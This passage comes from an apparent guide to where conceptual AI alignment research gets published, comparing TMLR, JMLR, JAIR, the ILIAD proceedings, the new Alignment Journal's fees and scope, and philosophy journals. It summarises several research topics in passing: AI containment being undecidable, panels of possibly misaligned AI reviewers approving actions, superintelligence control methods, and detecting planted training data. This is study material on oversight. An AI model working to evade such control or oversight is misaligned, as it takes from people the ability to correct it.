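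TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of about nine weeks from submission to decision, but most decisions take longer. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) puts the median at 97 days for conference-length papers and 113 days for longer ones. NeurIPS took 126 days that year. TMLR's median for the shorter papers had risen by six days since 2023, and the editors suspected that unresponsive reviewers were part of the reason.

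Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, looked more closely at the last stage, using the public timestamps of 4,865 papers that had three reviews and a decision. TMLR asks editors to decide within five weeks of the third review, but 82.5% of papers took longer. The median was 45 days, and one paper in ten took more than 72. The rejection rate was about 28% however long the wait, so a long wait isn't a sign of rejection. Robertson concluded that the delay was pure process latency. That may be too harsh, because TMLR lets editors take extra time while authors and reviewers are still talking, which could be useful for a paper with a complicated argument. The timestamps don't show whether a delay came from useful discussion or neglect.

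According to Cho and colleagues, TMLR accepted 51% of all submissions in 2024, and 69% of those that went through review to a decision, so about a quarter were withdrawn or desk-rejected. Conceptual papers are most at risk at that stage, since it includes the editor's first check on scope and technical depth. TMLR's acceptance rates are well above those of the conferences because it has no quota and doesn't require significance. Acceptance shows that three reviewers and an editor found a paper sound, but not that it ranked in the top quarter of submissions.

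TMLR uses certifications, which are labels attached to accepted papers, to mark work that deserves more attention:

- **Outstanding** is the equivalent of a best-paper award at a leading conference.
- **Featured** goes to papers that would probably have earned a talk at such a conference.
- **Survey** marks an exceptionally thorough or insightful survey. TMLR gave 28 in 2024, out of roughly 900 papers published.
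- **Reproducibility** marks papers that add substantially to the work they reproduce.
- **Expert** shows that an author is a highly rated TMLR reviewer, so it says little about the paper.
- **J2C**, short for "journal to conference", means that the reviewers and editor thought the paper suitable for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

TMLR leaves significance out of its acceptance decisions but considers it when awarding certifications. A reviewer who thinks a conceptual paper is sound but unimportant has to recommend acceptance, and can then decline to recommend a certification.

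### Alignment papers in TMLR

TMLR's best-known alignment papers are surveys. Casper, Davies, Shi and colleagues published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* there in 2023. In this method, developers train one model to predict which of a language model's answers people prefer, then use its predictions to train the language model. The survey sorts the method's problems into those with the human feedback, the model that predicts it and the final training. It also separates problems that researchers could solve within the method from fundamental ones, such as people's inability to judge work too difficult for them to follow, which require a different approach. The paper reviews a large literature, but this division is a conceptual claim, and it is what made the paper useful to people planning research.

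*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov, Rando and colleagues, 2024) comes even closer to a research agenda. It names 18 challenges concerning the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society. From these it derives more than 200 research questions. It runs to well over a hundred pages, which is too long for any machine learning conference.

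TMLR continued to publish this type of paper in 2025. In September TMLR (2025) announced a Survey Certification for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues set out the problems researchers must solve to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. In the abstract, they call for both conceptual and practical improvements. A week later TMLR gave the same certification to a survey of representation engineering, the practice of reading and changing a model's internal states to control its behaviour.

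The survey format helps because reviewers can check whether the cited papers support the description of a problem, even if they are unsure about the agenda built on it. But an author can't use the format for a subject with almost no literature, and there was little to survey when Soares and his coauthors wrote *Corrigibility*.

TMLR has published at least one agenda-setting paper that is not a survey. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues argue that making an AI agent behave well is not enough, because people who deal with it also need to know who is responsible for its actions. They propose shared systems outside the agent, such as ones that link its actions to a user or reverse harmful transactions, and list research directions for each. The paper mainly contributes a concept and an agenda, so TMLR's evidence criterion doesn't exclude such work in principle.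 But its proposals concern practical tools for existing systems, which are easier for reviewers to judge than a theory of how future systems might come to deceive people.

Few of TMLR's newest papers are theoretical in that sense. Among the first hundred titles for August 2026 in TMLR's *Accepted papers*, the closest to the usual concerns of alignment is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Slama, Souly, Summerfield and colleagues, and researchers answer that question with experiments. Several other papers are about steering or interpreting models. No title indicates a non-experimental argument about alignment, although titles can mislead and one month is a short period.

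arXiv's new rules give researchers another reason to submit surveys to TMLR. Surveys must now be accepted for publication before they are posted on arXiv, and acceptance by TMLR should be enough. Casper's and Anwar's groups both posted their surveys on arXiv months before TMLR published them, but under the new rules they would have had to wait for acceptance. While a survey is under review at TMLR, other researchers can read and cite the anonymous copy on OpenReview.

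### Presenting a journal paper at a conference

Journal authors miss the audience that comes with a conference paper. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR try to make up for this by letting some of them present their work as posters. *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, sets out the rules. Extended versions of conference papers are excluded. Any other recent JMLR paper qualifies, but a TMLR paper also needs a J2C, Featured or Outstanding certification. Papers remain eligible for at most two years, and authors can present each one only once.

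Eligible authors fill in a form to choose one of three conferences. Each conference accepts every eligible request, without reviewing the paper again, until it reaches its limit, which was 150 papers in 2026. The paper doesn't enter the conference proceedings, so an author who presents it at NeurIPS can mention the presentation on a CV but can only list the paper as a TMLR publication.

TMLR joined the three conferences' joint scheme in October 2025. The scheme began with only JMLR papers, for NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICML 2023. ICLR had already invited a few certified TMLR papers in 2024 and widened the invitation in 2025, when organisers selected 75. NeurIPS's own journal track in 2025 had 34 papers, 14 from JMLR and 20 from the Annals of Statistics.

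*Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 papers, of which 64 came from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the Annals of Statistics. Judging by their titles, none of the first 41 TMLR papers on the list is about alignment. The closest two are about finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a given task, and detecting data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Three titles contain a form of the word "align", but those papers are about models that process images. The other 47 papers on the list could still include a few on alignment.

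A lack of room can't explain the shortage, because JMLR and TMLR together supplied only 80 papers against a limit of 150. Either few alignment papers had the certification they needed or their authors didn't ask to present. TMLR gives the J2C certification when reviewers think a paper would suit a conference, so they can still keep an accepted conceptual paper out of NeurIPS if they think it doesn't belong there.

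### JMLR and the broader AI journals

TMLR's editors advise authors to send TMLR shorter, unpublished work, and to send JMLR longer work that includes material they have already published. The first three papers in JMLR's 2025 volume are 61, 60 and 50 pages long. JMLR covers all areas of machine learning. It asks reviewers to check whether experiments or theoretical analyses support a paper's claims, and expects theoretical papers to discuss their practical use. In 2021 the median JMLR paper waited more than 200 days for its first reviews and a recommendation, before any revision.

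JMLR's closest recent match to theoretical alignment work is *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often explain a large neural network by describing a much simpler process it supposedly carries out. The paper defines mathematically when such an explanation is faithful. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple description must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's aims by looking inside it.

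The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) covers the whole of AI, so the off-switch paper would fit its scope. In 2021 JAIR published *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. If such a procedure existed, someone could take any harmless program, add a harmful instruction at the end, and use the procedure to check whether the result is harmful. The result would be harmful exactly when the original program eventually finishes, so the procedure would also reveal which programs finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The proof is sound but implies little about any particular system, because developers could choose to run only programs whose safety they can verify. JAIR has also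 published essays under the label "Viewpoint", so it is a possible outlet for arguments.

*Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's oldest journals, published *Discovering Agents* by Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues in 2023. The paper defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that has learned its way through a maze will change its route if someone moves the cheese, but a ball rolling through the maze won't. The paper formalises this definition and gives a method for identifying agents from causal experiments. The journal also published *Reward is Enough* (2021), an essay without theorems or experiments in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. All four were already leading figures in reinforcement learning, so a similar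 essay by an unknown author might not get in.

*ACM Computing Surveys* publishes surveys and tutorials, so an author can propose a research agenda there only as part of a review. It published *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey* (Ji, Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which organises the field around four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

The dates of these papers give some idea of how long each route takes:

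| Journal | Publishes | Typical length | Example, from first preprint to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLR | Machine learning, including surveys | Up to 12 pages, longer if needed | *Foundational Challenges*: April to September 2024 |
| JMLR | Machine learning | Often 50 pages or more | *Causal Abstraction*: January 2023 to 2025 |
| JAIR | All of AI | Varies (12 pages in this example) | *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*: 2016 to 2021 |
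| *Artificial Intelligence* | All of AI | Long papers | *Discovering Agents*: August 2022 to 2023 |
| *ACM Computing Surveys* | Surveys and tutorials | Up to about 35 pages | *AI Alignment*: October 2023 to 2025 |

One paper per journal is a crude measure, and the gaps include any time spent revising before submission or trying other venues, which could account for much of JAIR's five years. Still, a doctoral student who needs a publication within a year would take a considerable risk with any of the older journals. The new Alignment Journal specialises in alignment, but none of these five does, so an author also has to explain to editors from other fields why the problem is worth their reviewers' time.

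## The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal

Some alignment researchers have built their own outlets, where authors don't have to explain to outside editors why their problem matters. They started with the proceedings of ILIAD, a series of conferences on mathematical alignment research. Some of the same people then founded the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors on 22 October 2026.

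### The first ILIAD proceedings

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley, California, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. According to Proceedings of ILIAD (2025), the organisers wanted to bring together two groups whose complaints about each other were partly fair. Academics thought that alignment researchers were sloppy, reinvented old ideas and didn't engage with their strongest critics. Alignment researchers thought that academics were slow, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to confront the hard problems.

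The proceedings came out more than eight months after the conference, with nine papers. The organisers called the delay silly and said that review should take two months at most. They had little experience of running peer review, had other priorities, and found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They also asked each author to review two randomly assigned papers, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Alignment researchers make the same complaint about large conferences, but it also arose at this specialist event because an expert on decision theory may know very little about the mathematics of neural networks.

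On the other hand, enough people submitted papers, which had been the organisers' main uncertainty. The organisers also thought the overall quality was good, though they were judging papers they had chosen themselves.

The proceedings were non-archival, so submitting carried almost no risk, but an accepted paper looked much like a workshop paper on a CV. The organisers set a broad scope, asking whether a topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. When a commenter asked about a taxonomy of how different fields define "agent", the organisers replied that they would love to see one. Reviewers for a position-paper track would want the taxonomy to come with a recommendation.

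### Paying reviewers at ODYSSEY

For the 2025 conference, called ODYSSEY, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether it was positive or negative. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a review summary, then called a reviewer abstract, which is a reader's guide that appears beside the authors' abstract. Papers had 2.5 reviews on average, at an average of $300 each, so with the summary each paper cost about $850.

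Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues reported preliminary results in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly, but after the conference they were slow to answer the authors' replies. The organisers couldn't tell whether the promised fee or the conference deadline had made the first reports prompt. They also hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme. ODYSSEY therefore shows that people will review for a promised fee, but not whether the fee improved their work, because there was no unpaid group for comparison.

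The review summaries are better evidence because anyone can read them. One concerns *Communication & Trust*, Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski asks when such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. To answer, he has to define a fair decision problem, one that rewards or punishes agents only for their decisions. For example, a problem that paid out only to agents written in a particular programming language would be unfair.

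Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, explained this in his summary and then listed cautions for readers. The formalism is dense, the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and the framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise one another. He wrote that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, because the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts by formalising them. A conference reviewer could make all these remarks in a rejection, but in a review summary they show a decision theorist that the paper is worth the effort and warn other readers off.

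The organisers asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a paper's deficiencies without calling it weak, so that readers could form their own opinion. They had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but there was very little conflict. That may be partly because authors can object to a summary, and can withdraw the paper if they don't get a change they want, so a reviewer who wants to avoid an argument might soften a criticism.

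### The case against existing venues

In their April post, Riedel and colleagues argued that alignment research is scattered across venues, none of which serves it well:

- **Traditional journals** are slow, expensive and conservative, and often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it.
- **Machine learning conferences** value short-term capabilities over long-term conceptual understanding. Their reviewers come from a restricted pool and are rushed and poorly motivated. Conferences also often don't support work that goes beyond conventional computer science.
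- **Workshops** filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't provide formal publications that help a career. Their papers are also of limited use in explaining AI risk to the public.
- **Preprints and forum posts** spread quickly, but only the most popular tend to get deep expert review. Universities don't count commenting on them as reviewing, so experts have little reason to do it.

Some of these criticisms are too broad. TMLR is a journal but usually decides within a few months, conferences have long accepted theoretical alignment papers, and a specialist workshop can find reviewers who know its subject well.

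The complaint about informal review is the most persuasive. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal on the Alignment Forum, also said that researchers who publish only there or on arXiv struggle to get deep feedback. One commenter doubted that a journal would help. Peer review of several of their physics papers had produced one useful comment, about a typo in an equation, and they saw peer review mainly as a way of guarding status. The founders of the Alignment Journal need to show that their reviewers give more useful feedback.

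The founders chose a journal over a conference, although conferences carry most of the credit in machine learning. A journal can publish papers all year and draw reviewers from neighbouring fields, whereas a conference would rely heavily on its own submitters to review. Conference deadlines make people work faster, but they also make reviewing sloppier. The founders could add a conference later. For now, the journal's authors also miss the audience a conference paper gets, because the joint scheme for presenting journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR doesn't include the Alignment Journal.

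### Prestige and information

When *The Alignment Journal* opened to everyone, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) presented its theory of change there, including the economics of prestige and information in scholarly publishing. They treat both as externalities, effects on people who had no part in a decision.

The information half of the argument is that journals publish too little of what reviewers learn. After two weeks with a paper, a reviewer knows which steps are doubtful, how the result relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. Most journals publish only the fact that they accepted the paper, so hundreds of readers repeat some of the reviewer's work. Reviewers gain nothing from sparing them the effort, which makes review a public good that researchers supply too little of. The Alignment Journal therefore pays for the review and publishes a condensed version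 of it. Some conferences already put their reviews online, but the founders think that public discussion makes reviewers less honest and authors more defensive, and that readers have trouble following a meandering argument over several rounds.

Prestige is harder to produce. A journal can look more selective by rejecting good papers, but this delays their publication, which hurts authors and readers. The founders would rather combine a modest bar for acceptance with awards for the best papers, as TMLR does with its certifications. They acknowledge that if editors choose the winners, most of the prestige will depend on decisions that are less transparent than reviewers' verdicts and harder to appeal.

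A review summary also does little for an author whose application is one of two hundred. A committee member who won't read the paper probably won't read the summary either, and will look at the name of the journal. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026) points out to young philosophers that academics infer a researcher's quality from the venues on their CV. The inference is partly self-fulfilling, because authors send what they think is their best work to the journals with the best reputations. A new journal therefore has to attract strong papers before publishing in it can help an author's career.

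Reason's *How Nature Became a 'Prestige' Journal* attributes the early survival of *Nature*, founded in 1869, largely to a wealthy patron, well-connected contributors and fast publication. The Alignment Journal has donors and well-known editors, and it plans to publish quickly. But *Nature* is famous because it succeeded, and rivals such as *The Reader* had folded within a few years, so its history alone doesn't show how likely a new journal is to succeed.

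### How a paper moves through the journal

Before submitting to the Alignment Journal, the author posts a preprint under their own name on arXiv, SSRN (economics), ECCC (theoretical computer science), PhilPapers (philosophy) or PsyArXiv (psychology). The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the repository doesn't allow, and the author only has to explain this to the editor. The exception matters for conceptual work because arXiv won't take a computer science position paper until a journal or conference has accepted it. A philosopher could post such a paper on PhilPapers, or submit it without a preprint and cite arXiv's rule.

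The preprint requirement also means reviewers know who wrote the paper. The founders think hiding authors is hopeless now that most papers are online and language models can guess who wrote the rest. They may be right, but anonymity gives some protection to people without a famous name or university, including many independent alignment researchers.

One of the eight senior editors takes charge of each submission and usually recruits an action editor to lead the review. If the paper isn't rejected at once, its title and abstract go on the journal's home page, where any researcher can volunteer to review it, and the editors judge the volunteers on their expertise. The journal borrowed the idea from *SciPost Physics*, which lists its submissions publicly and invites reports on them. The founders hope to get reviewers as motivated as commenters on the Alignment Forum while keeping the editor's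 control over who takes part. Editors also plan to use language models to find possible reviewers in other fields, since a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it.

If a paper appears on the public list and the journal never publishes it, anyone can infer that the reviewers rejected it or the author withdrew it. The founders reported that most of the feedback on making the list public was positive, though it could deter researchers from fields where rejections stay private.

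Authors and reviewers then argue in private, with the reviewers anonymous. The founders want this to work like a moderated forum discussion, without an editor having to approve every step. Reviewers may ask clarifying questions before they write a full report. For a conceptual paper, an early question about what a term means could keep a reviewer from writing a report that misreads the thesis. The April plan was to publish the reviewers' names by default if the editors accept the paper, and reviewers can also sign the review summary.

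Authors and reviewers may use language models freely, a much looser rule than in NeurIPS's position-paper track. The founders plan to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, which costs about $30 to $50 a paper, but only after they submit their own reviews, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. The Alignment Journal's survey of such tools suggests that they will help theorists most. When AAAI had a model review all 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 conference, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, with one of the largest gaps in spotting technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging a paper's novelty and significance. The journal's AI reports are therefore likely to catch errors in proofs, but human reviewers will still have to judge whether a new distinction matters.

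The journal is archival, but it considers substantial expansions of conference papers if the authors disclose the earlier version and explain what is new. Adding proofs that the conference paper left out isn't enough, but new theoretical results or significant new insights may be. TMLR does not accept such expansions. An author with an eight-page position paper in the ICML proceedings could therefore develop the full argument for the Alignment Journal and keep the conference credit.

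### What a review pays

In April the Alignment Journal published a tentative fee schedule. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 for each page, leaving out appendices. The editor could double that sum for an excellent review. Each week saved on a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing the review summary would add $300. For a 20-page paper this gives:

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
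|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Review summary | – | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

Reviewing a paper would cost $2,100 with one reviewer of each kind, or $2,700 with a third reviewer on standard terms. The latter is close to the $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable, and more than three times what ODYSSEY spent. They point out that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add between 1.5% and 6%.

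The schedule's per-page rate does not always match the time a review takes. If the off-switch paper kept its conference format, with nine pages of text and the proofs in an appendix, a standard review delivered a week early would earn $380, with nothing extra for checking the proofs. The founders mention setting an "effective page length" for long appendices, which could fix this. A 40-page essay with no proofs would earn the same reviewer $1,000, although a page of prose usually takes less time to check than a page of mathematics. The founders recognize that a per-page rate could lead editors with tight budgets to prefer short papers, but they accept this because long papers do take up more of reviewers' time.

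Riedel and colleagues acknowledged other risks. Reviewers might dispute an editor's opinion of their work or suspect that favourable reviews pay better, and editors might reward their friends. Outsiders might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some good reviewers can't accept a fee, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, and foreign students on education visas. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

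By 22 October the Alignment Journal was promising on its home page that reviewers are paid "with a bonus for being early", but it gave no amounts there. The founders had said in April that they would adjust the rates as they learned, or drop payment if it had bad effects, so current rates may differ from those in the table.

### What the journal accepts

The Alignment Journal seeks claims whose importance doesn't depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Its examples include theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It welcomes experiments that test or support such claims. The toy simulation in the off-switch paper would therefore not count against the paper, and it would not need to be the main contribution.

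Editors and reviewers judge submissions by three criteria:

- **Correctness** means that the claims are worthy of belief. Proofs must be right and arguments sound, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary. The author of the off-switch paper might have to say there that the theorem assumes a person who never makes a mistake.
- **Insight** means that the paper advances the principled understanding of intelligent systems. It needn't be new in the strict sense, so a paper that translates a result from economics for alignment researchers could qualify.
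- **Value** means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

The value criterion makes the journal more demanding than TMLR, but a small audience with a strong interest is enough to meet it. A paper on the theory of shutdown that twenty people urgently need to read would pass, even if it interested no one else at a machine learning conference.

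The journal also welcomes negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. The 2015 workshop paper *Corrigibility* fits that description almost exactly.

Most of the common reasons the journal lists for desk rejection concern empirical work. Editors will turn away benchmarks, datasets, and training techniques justified mainly by their performance, and evaluations of what a model can or tends to do that make no theoretical or conceptual advance. They will also turn away attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Empirical alignment researchers therefore have to add something their papers were not mainly about, as conceptual authors do at other outlets.

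Two items on the list directly affect conceptual authors. Editors will reject surveys without deep synthesis, and agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Reviewers for a position-paper track judge how well an author defends a disputable view about what should be done, whereas the Alignment Journal's editors look for a strong contribution, whether or not the paper defends such a view.

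The Alignment Journal is a natural home for papers that fall between the conference tracks, such as a paper that offers a definition of deception that handles hard cases better than its rivals but makes no recommendations. The paper that separates three concepts of alignment would also have a fair chance, because its distinctions are its main contribution. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* would be a borderline case. The journal says it is unlikely for now to review work on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI, although Jan Kulveit, who led that paper, is one of the journal's senior editors.

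### Philosophy and the risk of seeming soft

Soon after the founders announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including ideas the author hadn't yet settled. One founder replied that a new technical journal takes a risk if it also publishes subjects with less objective standards, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. The founders could divide the journal into mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections, but thought this would be hard to do well before it had a reputation. They also said a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless.

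The scope they eventually published includes moral philosophy, metaethics and decision theory, so they did not let the worry keep philosophers out, but it still shows in the demand for precision. An exploratory essay that helps readers see a problem differently but makes no claim a critic could refute has little chance of acceptance, though some of the founding texts of alignment research were essays of that sort.

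The founders also said that they can review a field well only if they have a good editor in it. Seth Lazar, who helped run NeurIPS's position-paper track in 2026, is the only professional philosopher among the eight senior editors. Most of the others are mathematicians, computer scientists or statisticians, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game. Someone submitting a theoretical paper can expect several editors to understand it, but someone submitting a philosophical paper depends heavily on Lazar, who is busy, and on the action editors he can recruit.

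### Dependence on donors

The journal doesn't charge authors and plans to make every paper free to read, so donors pay for everything. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, covered the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller sum, and NTT Research supports the journal in kind. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that runs a research fellowship, is its parent organisation until it can become independent.

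Because the journal pays its reviewers, it becomes more expensive to run as it succeeds. Reviewing 100 papers a year at $3,000 each would cost $300,000 in reviewer fees alone, and the journal would have to pay most of the fee even for papers it rejected. At the same rate, publishing about 900 papers a year, as TMLR does, would cost $2.7 million before counting rejections. The founders expect funders to come forward if the journal earns respect. That is plausible while it stays small, but if the money runs out, reviewers used to a fee may be harder to recruit.

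Donors could also affect how independent the journal seems. When a commenter asked whether the journal would accept support from AI companies, one founder answered that the risk of bias, and of seeming biased, outweighed the benefit, though the journal might consider personal donations from the companies' employees. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on the advisory board, works on AI safety at OpenAI. A board with expertise in alignment and no such ties would be hard to find. The journal has so far arranged for members of the advisory board, who don't normally handle papers, to hear complaints against editors.

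### The first authors

Publishing in the journal is a risk for early authors, because most committees won't recognise its name and no ranking list is likely to include it yet. They also can't send the paper to a better-known venue later. Riedel and colleagues named this restriction as a disadvantage when they proposed archival status, but thought that people respect archival publications more. The journal plans to give each paper a DOI and to register for an ISSN, which databases need but which won't persuade a committee that the journal is good.

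The risk is smallest for someone who already has a job, or whose paper has no other outlet. A doctoral student who needs a paper at a leading conference to graduate would do better to submit there first, then send the journal an expanded version if there is enough new material. The journal's founders have promised to keep accepted papers online if it closes.

On 22 October the journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published papers. Three of the four are theoretical. One, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two assumptions from an earlier theorem that any sufficiently capable general agent must contain a usable model of its surroundings. Another, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, identifies conditions under which an agent that passed an idealised test of its values would still cause a catastrophe.

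The third theoretical paper, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, studies when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions, even if none of the reviewers is aligned with the person they work for. For example, suppose the person cares equally about speed and accuracy, one reviewer cares only about speed, and the other only about accuracy. If an action needs both approvals, neither speed nor accuracy can get worse, so the person can't end up worse off. If one approval is enough, the first reviewer could approve an action that gains 1 unit of speed but loses 5 of accuracy. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel could ignore any single objection and still be safe. The paper proves a general condition of this kind and includes experiments with existing models.

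*Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* is the only paper without a theorem in its abstract. It examines more than twenty proposed methods of controlling a superintelligent system, concentrating on their limitations, and will test how the editors apply their rule about surveys. The journal invited selected authors before it opened, so these four papers may reflect the editors' tastes more than the range of work people want to submit.

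The journal was looking for nine reviewers for the four papers and had found three. Two of the three were for the survey, and two of the theoretical papers had no reviewers.

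## Philosophy journals as an outlet for alignment research

The founders of the Alignment Journal worried that publishing philosophy could make the journal look soft. Philosophy journals routinely publish arguments, and their referees are used to finding fault with them. In some ways, these journals are the closest thing conceptual alignment work has to a main conference track. Referees won't ask for an experiment, and an accepted paper counts as a full publication. But the chance of rejection is high, the process is long, and few machine learning researchers will recognise the journal's name.

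### What referees look for

A philosophy paper usually has a single author, who may take 25 or 30 pages to make one argument and answer objections. Referees normally don't know who wrote it, and neither do the editors at the Journal of the American Philosophical Association, which uses "triple anonymous" review. An independent researcher gets more protection there than at the Alignment Journal, where reviewers see the author's name.

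Decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* contains much of a referee report he wrote and explains how he judges papers. He wrote that a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, position itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He added that disagreeing with a paper is no reason to reject it, because he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers either.

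Schwarz's list doesn't require data, a falsifiable claim or a call to action. A paper that defines deception without making a recommendation is therefore eligible, though position-paper tracks would reject it. But the list includes significance, which TMLR's criteria leave out, so a paper making a sound but minor point may be rejected. Alignment researchers may also struggle to position their work correctly, because much of what they build on appeared in forum posts, while referees will expect them to know several decades of philosophy on the same question.

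### Acceptance rates and waiting times

The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP, 2024) collected philosophy journals' own figures for 2023. The average acceptance rate across 50 journals was 21.1%, not far below the rates at the main tracks of the large machine learning conferences. The best-known journals are much more selective. *Philosophical Review* accepted 2.2%, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* 3.3% and *Ethics* 1.5%. The *Ethics* figure may be too low. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), Jamie Dreier explained that it counted only the four papers accepted by April 2024, and that the journal later accepted many more of the 2023 submissions. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) accepted 10% of 607 submissions in 2024.

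A single round of review isn't especially slow. According to PJIP, journals took 14 days on average to reject a paper without sending it to referees and about 95 days to complete an external review, which is close to TMLR's median of 97 days for short papers. The whole process takes longer because journals accept few papers in the first round and authors can submit to only one journal at a time. The Journal of Philosophy, for example, doesn't accept papers that are under review elsewhere.

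In the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys, authors have reported 743 first decisions by *Philosophical Studies*. Of these, 6% were acceptances, and another 16% were requests for revision or conditional acceptances. Of the 131 decisions on revised or conditionally accepted papers, 81% were acceptances. A conceptual paper whose argument needs rebuilding therefore has a good chance of acceptance once an editor invites a revision, an opportunity that NeurIPS doesn't offer.

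The table gives authors' reports for the three journals that published the alignment papers discussed below. The figures come from PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)*.

| Journal | Reports | Months to first decision | Share of papers returned with comments | Quality of comments, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthese* | 69 | 3.5 | 99% | 3.7 |
| *Philosophical Studies* | 106 | 3.7 | 63% | 3.2 |
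| *The Journal of Philosophy* | 35 | 5.6 | 69% | 2.5 |

These are small samples from authors who chose to report. According to *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the surveys probably overstate acceptance rates but are still useful for comparing journals. *Synthese* is a good first choice for an author who mainly wants expert feedback.

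The average wait for a first decision, across all the journals in the surveys, was 3.2 months. At that rate, an author whose paper is accepted by the third journal they try will have spent nearly ten months waiting for first decisions. Revision adds more time, as does the wait between acceptance and publication, which PJIP reports as 91 days on average. Journals also sometimes stop taking submissions. The Journal of Philosophy did so on 16 January 2026 to clear a backlog of accepted papers, and planned to reopen on 17 August.

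### Decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*

The alignment paper in the most prestigious of the three journals, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), doesn't need AI for its argument. It proposes a new theory of rational choice, starting from a dispute between two established ones. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory, it chooses the action that would do most to cause one.

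In the puzzle behind the title, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death has already decided where to go, based on a perfect prediction of your choice. Suppose you follow causal decision theory and are 90% sure that you will stay. You then think Death will probably be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as you become more confident that you will flee, staying looks better. On one leading account, you end up 50.05% confident of staying, where both options are worth the same, so you may pay $1 to flee even though Death will be in Aleppo if you do.

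Levinstein and Soares's alternative, functional decision theory, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a good predictor can also work out. Death will have predicted whatever your procedure produces, so you should stay and save the dollar. Evidential decision theory also gets this case right, but they argued that it fails in another. An honest blackmailer who can predict your behaviour knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. He writes to you only if you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or if you have termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is good evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the termites are there.

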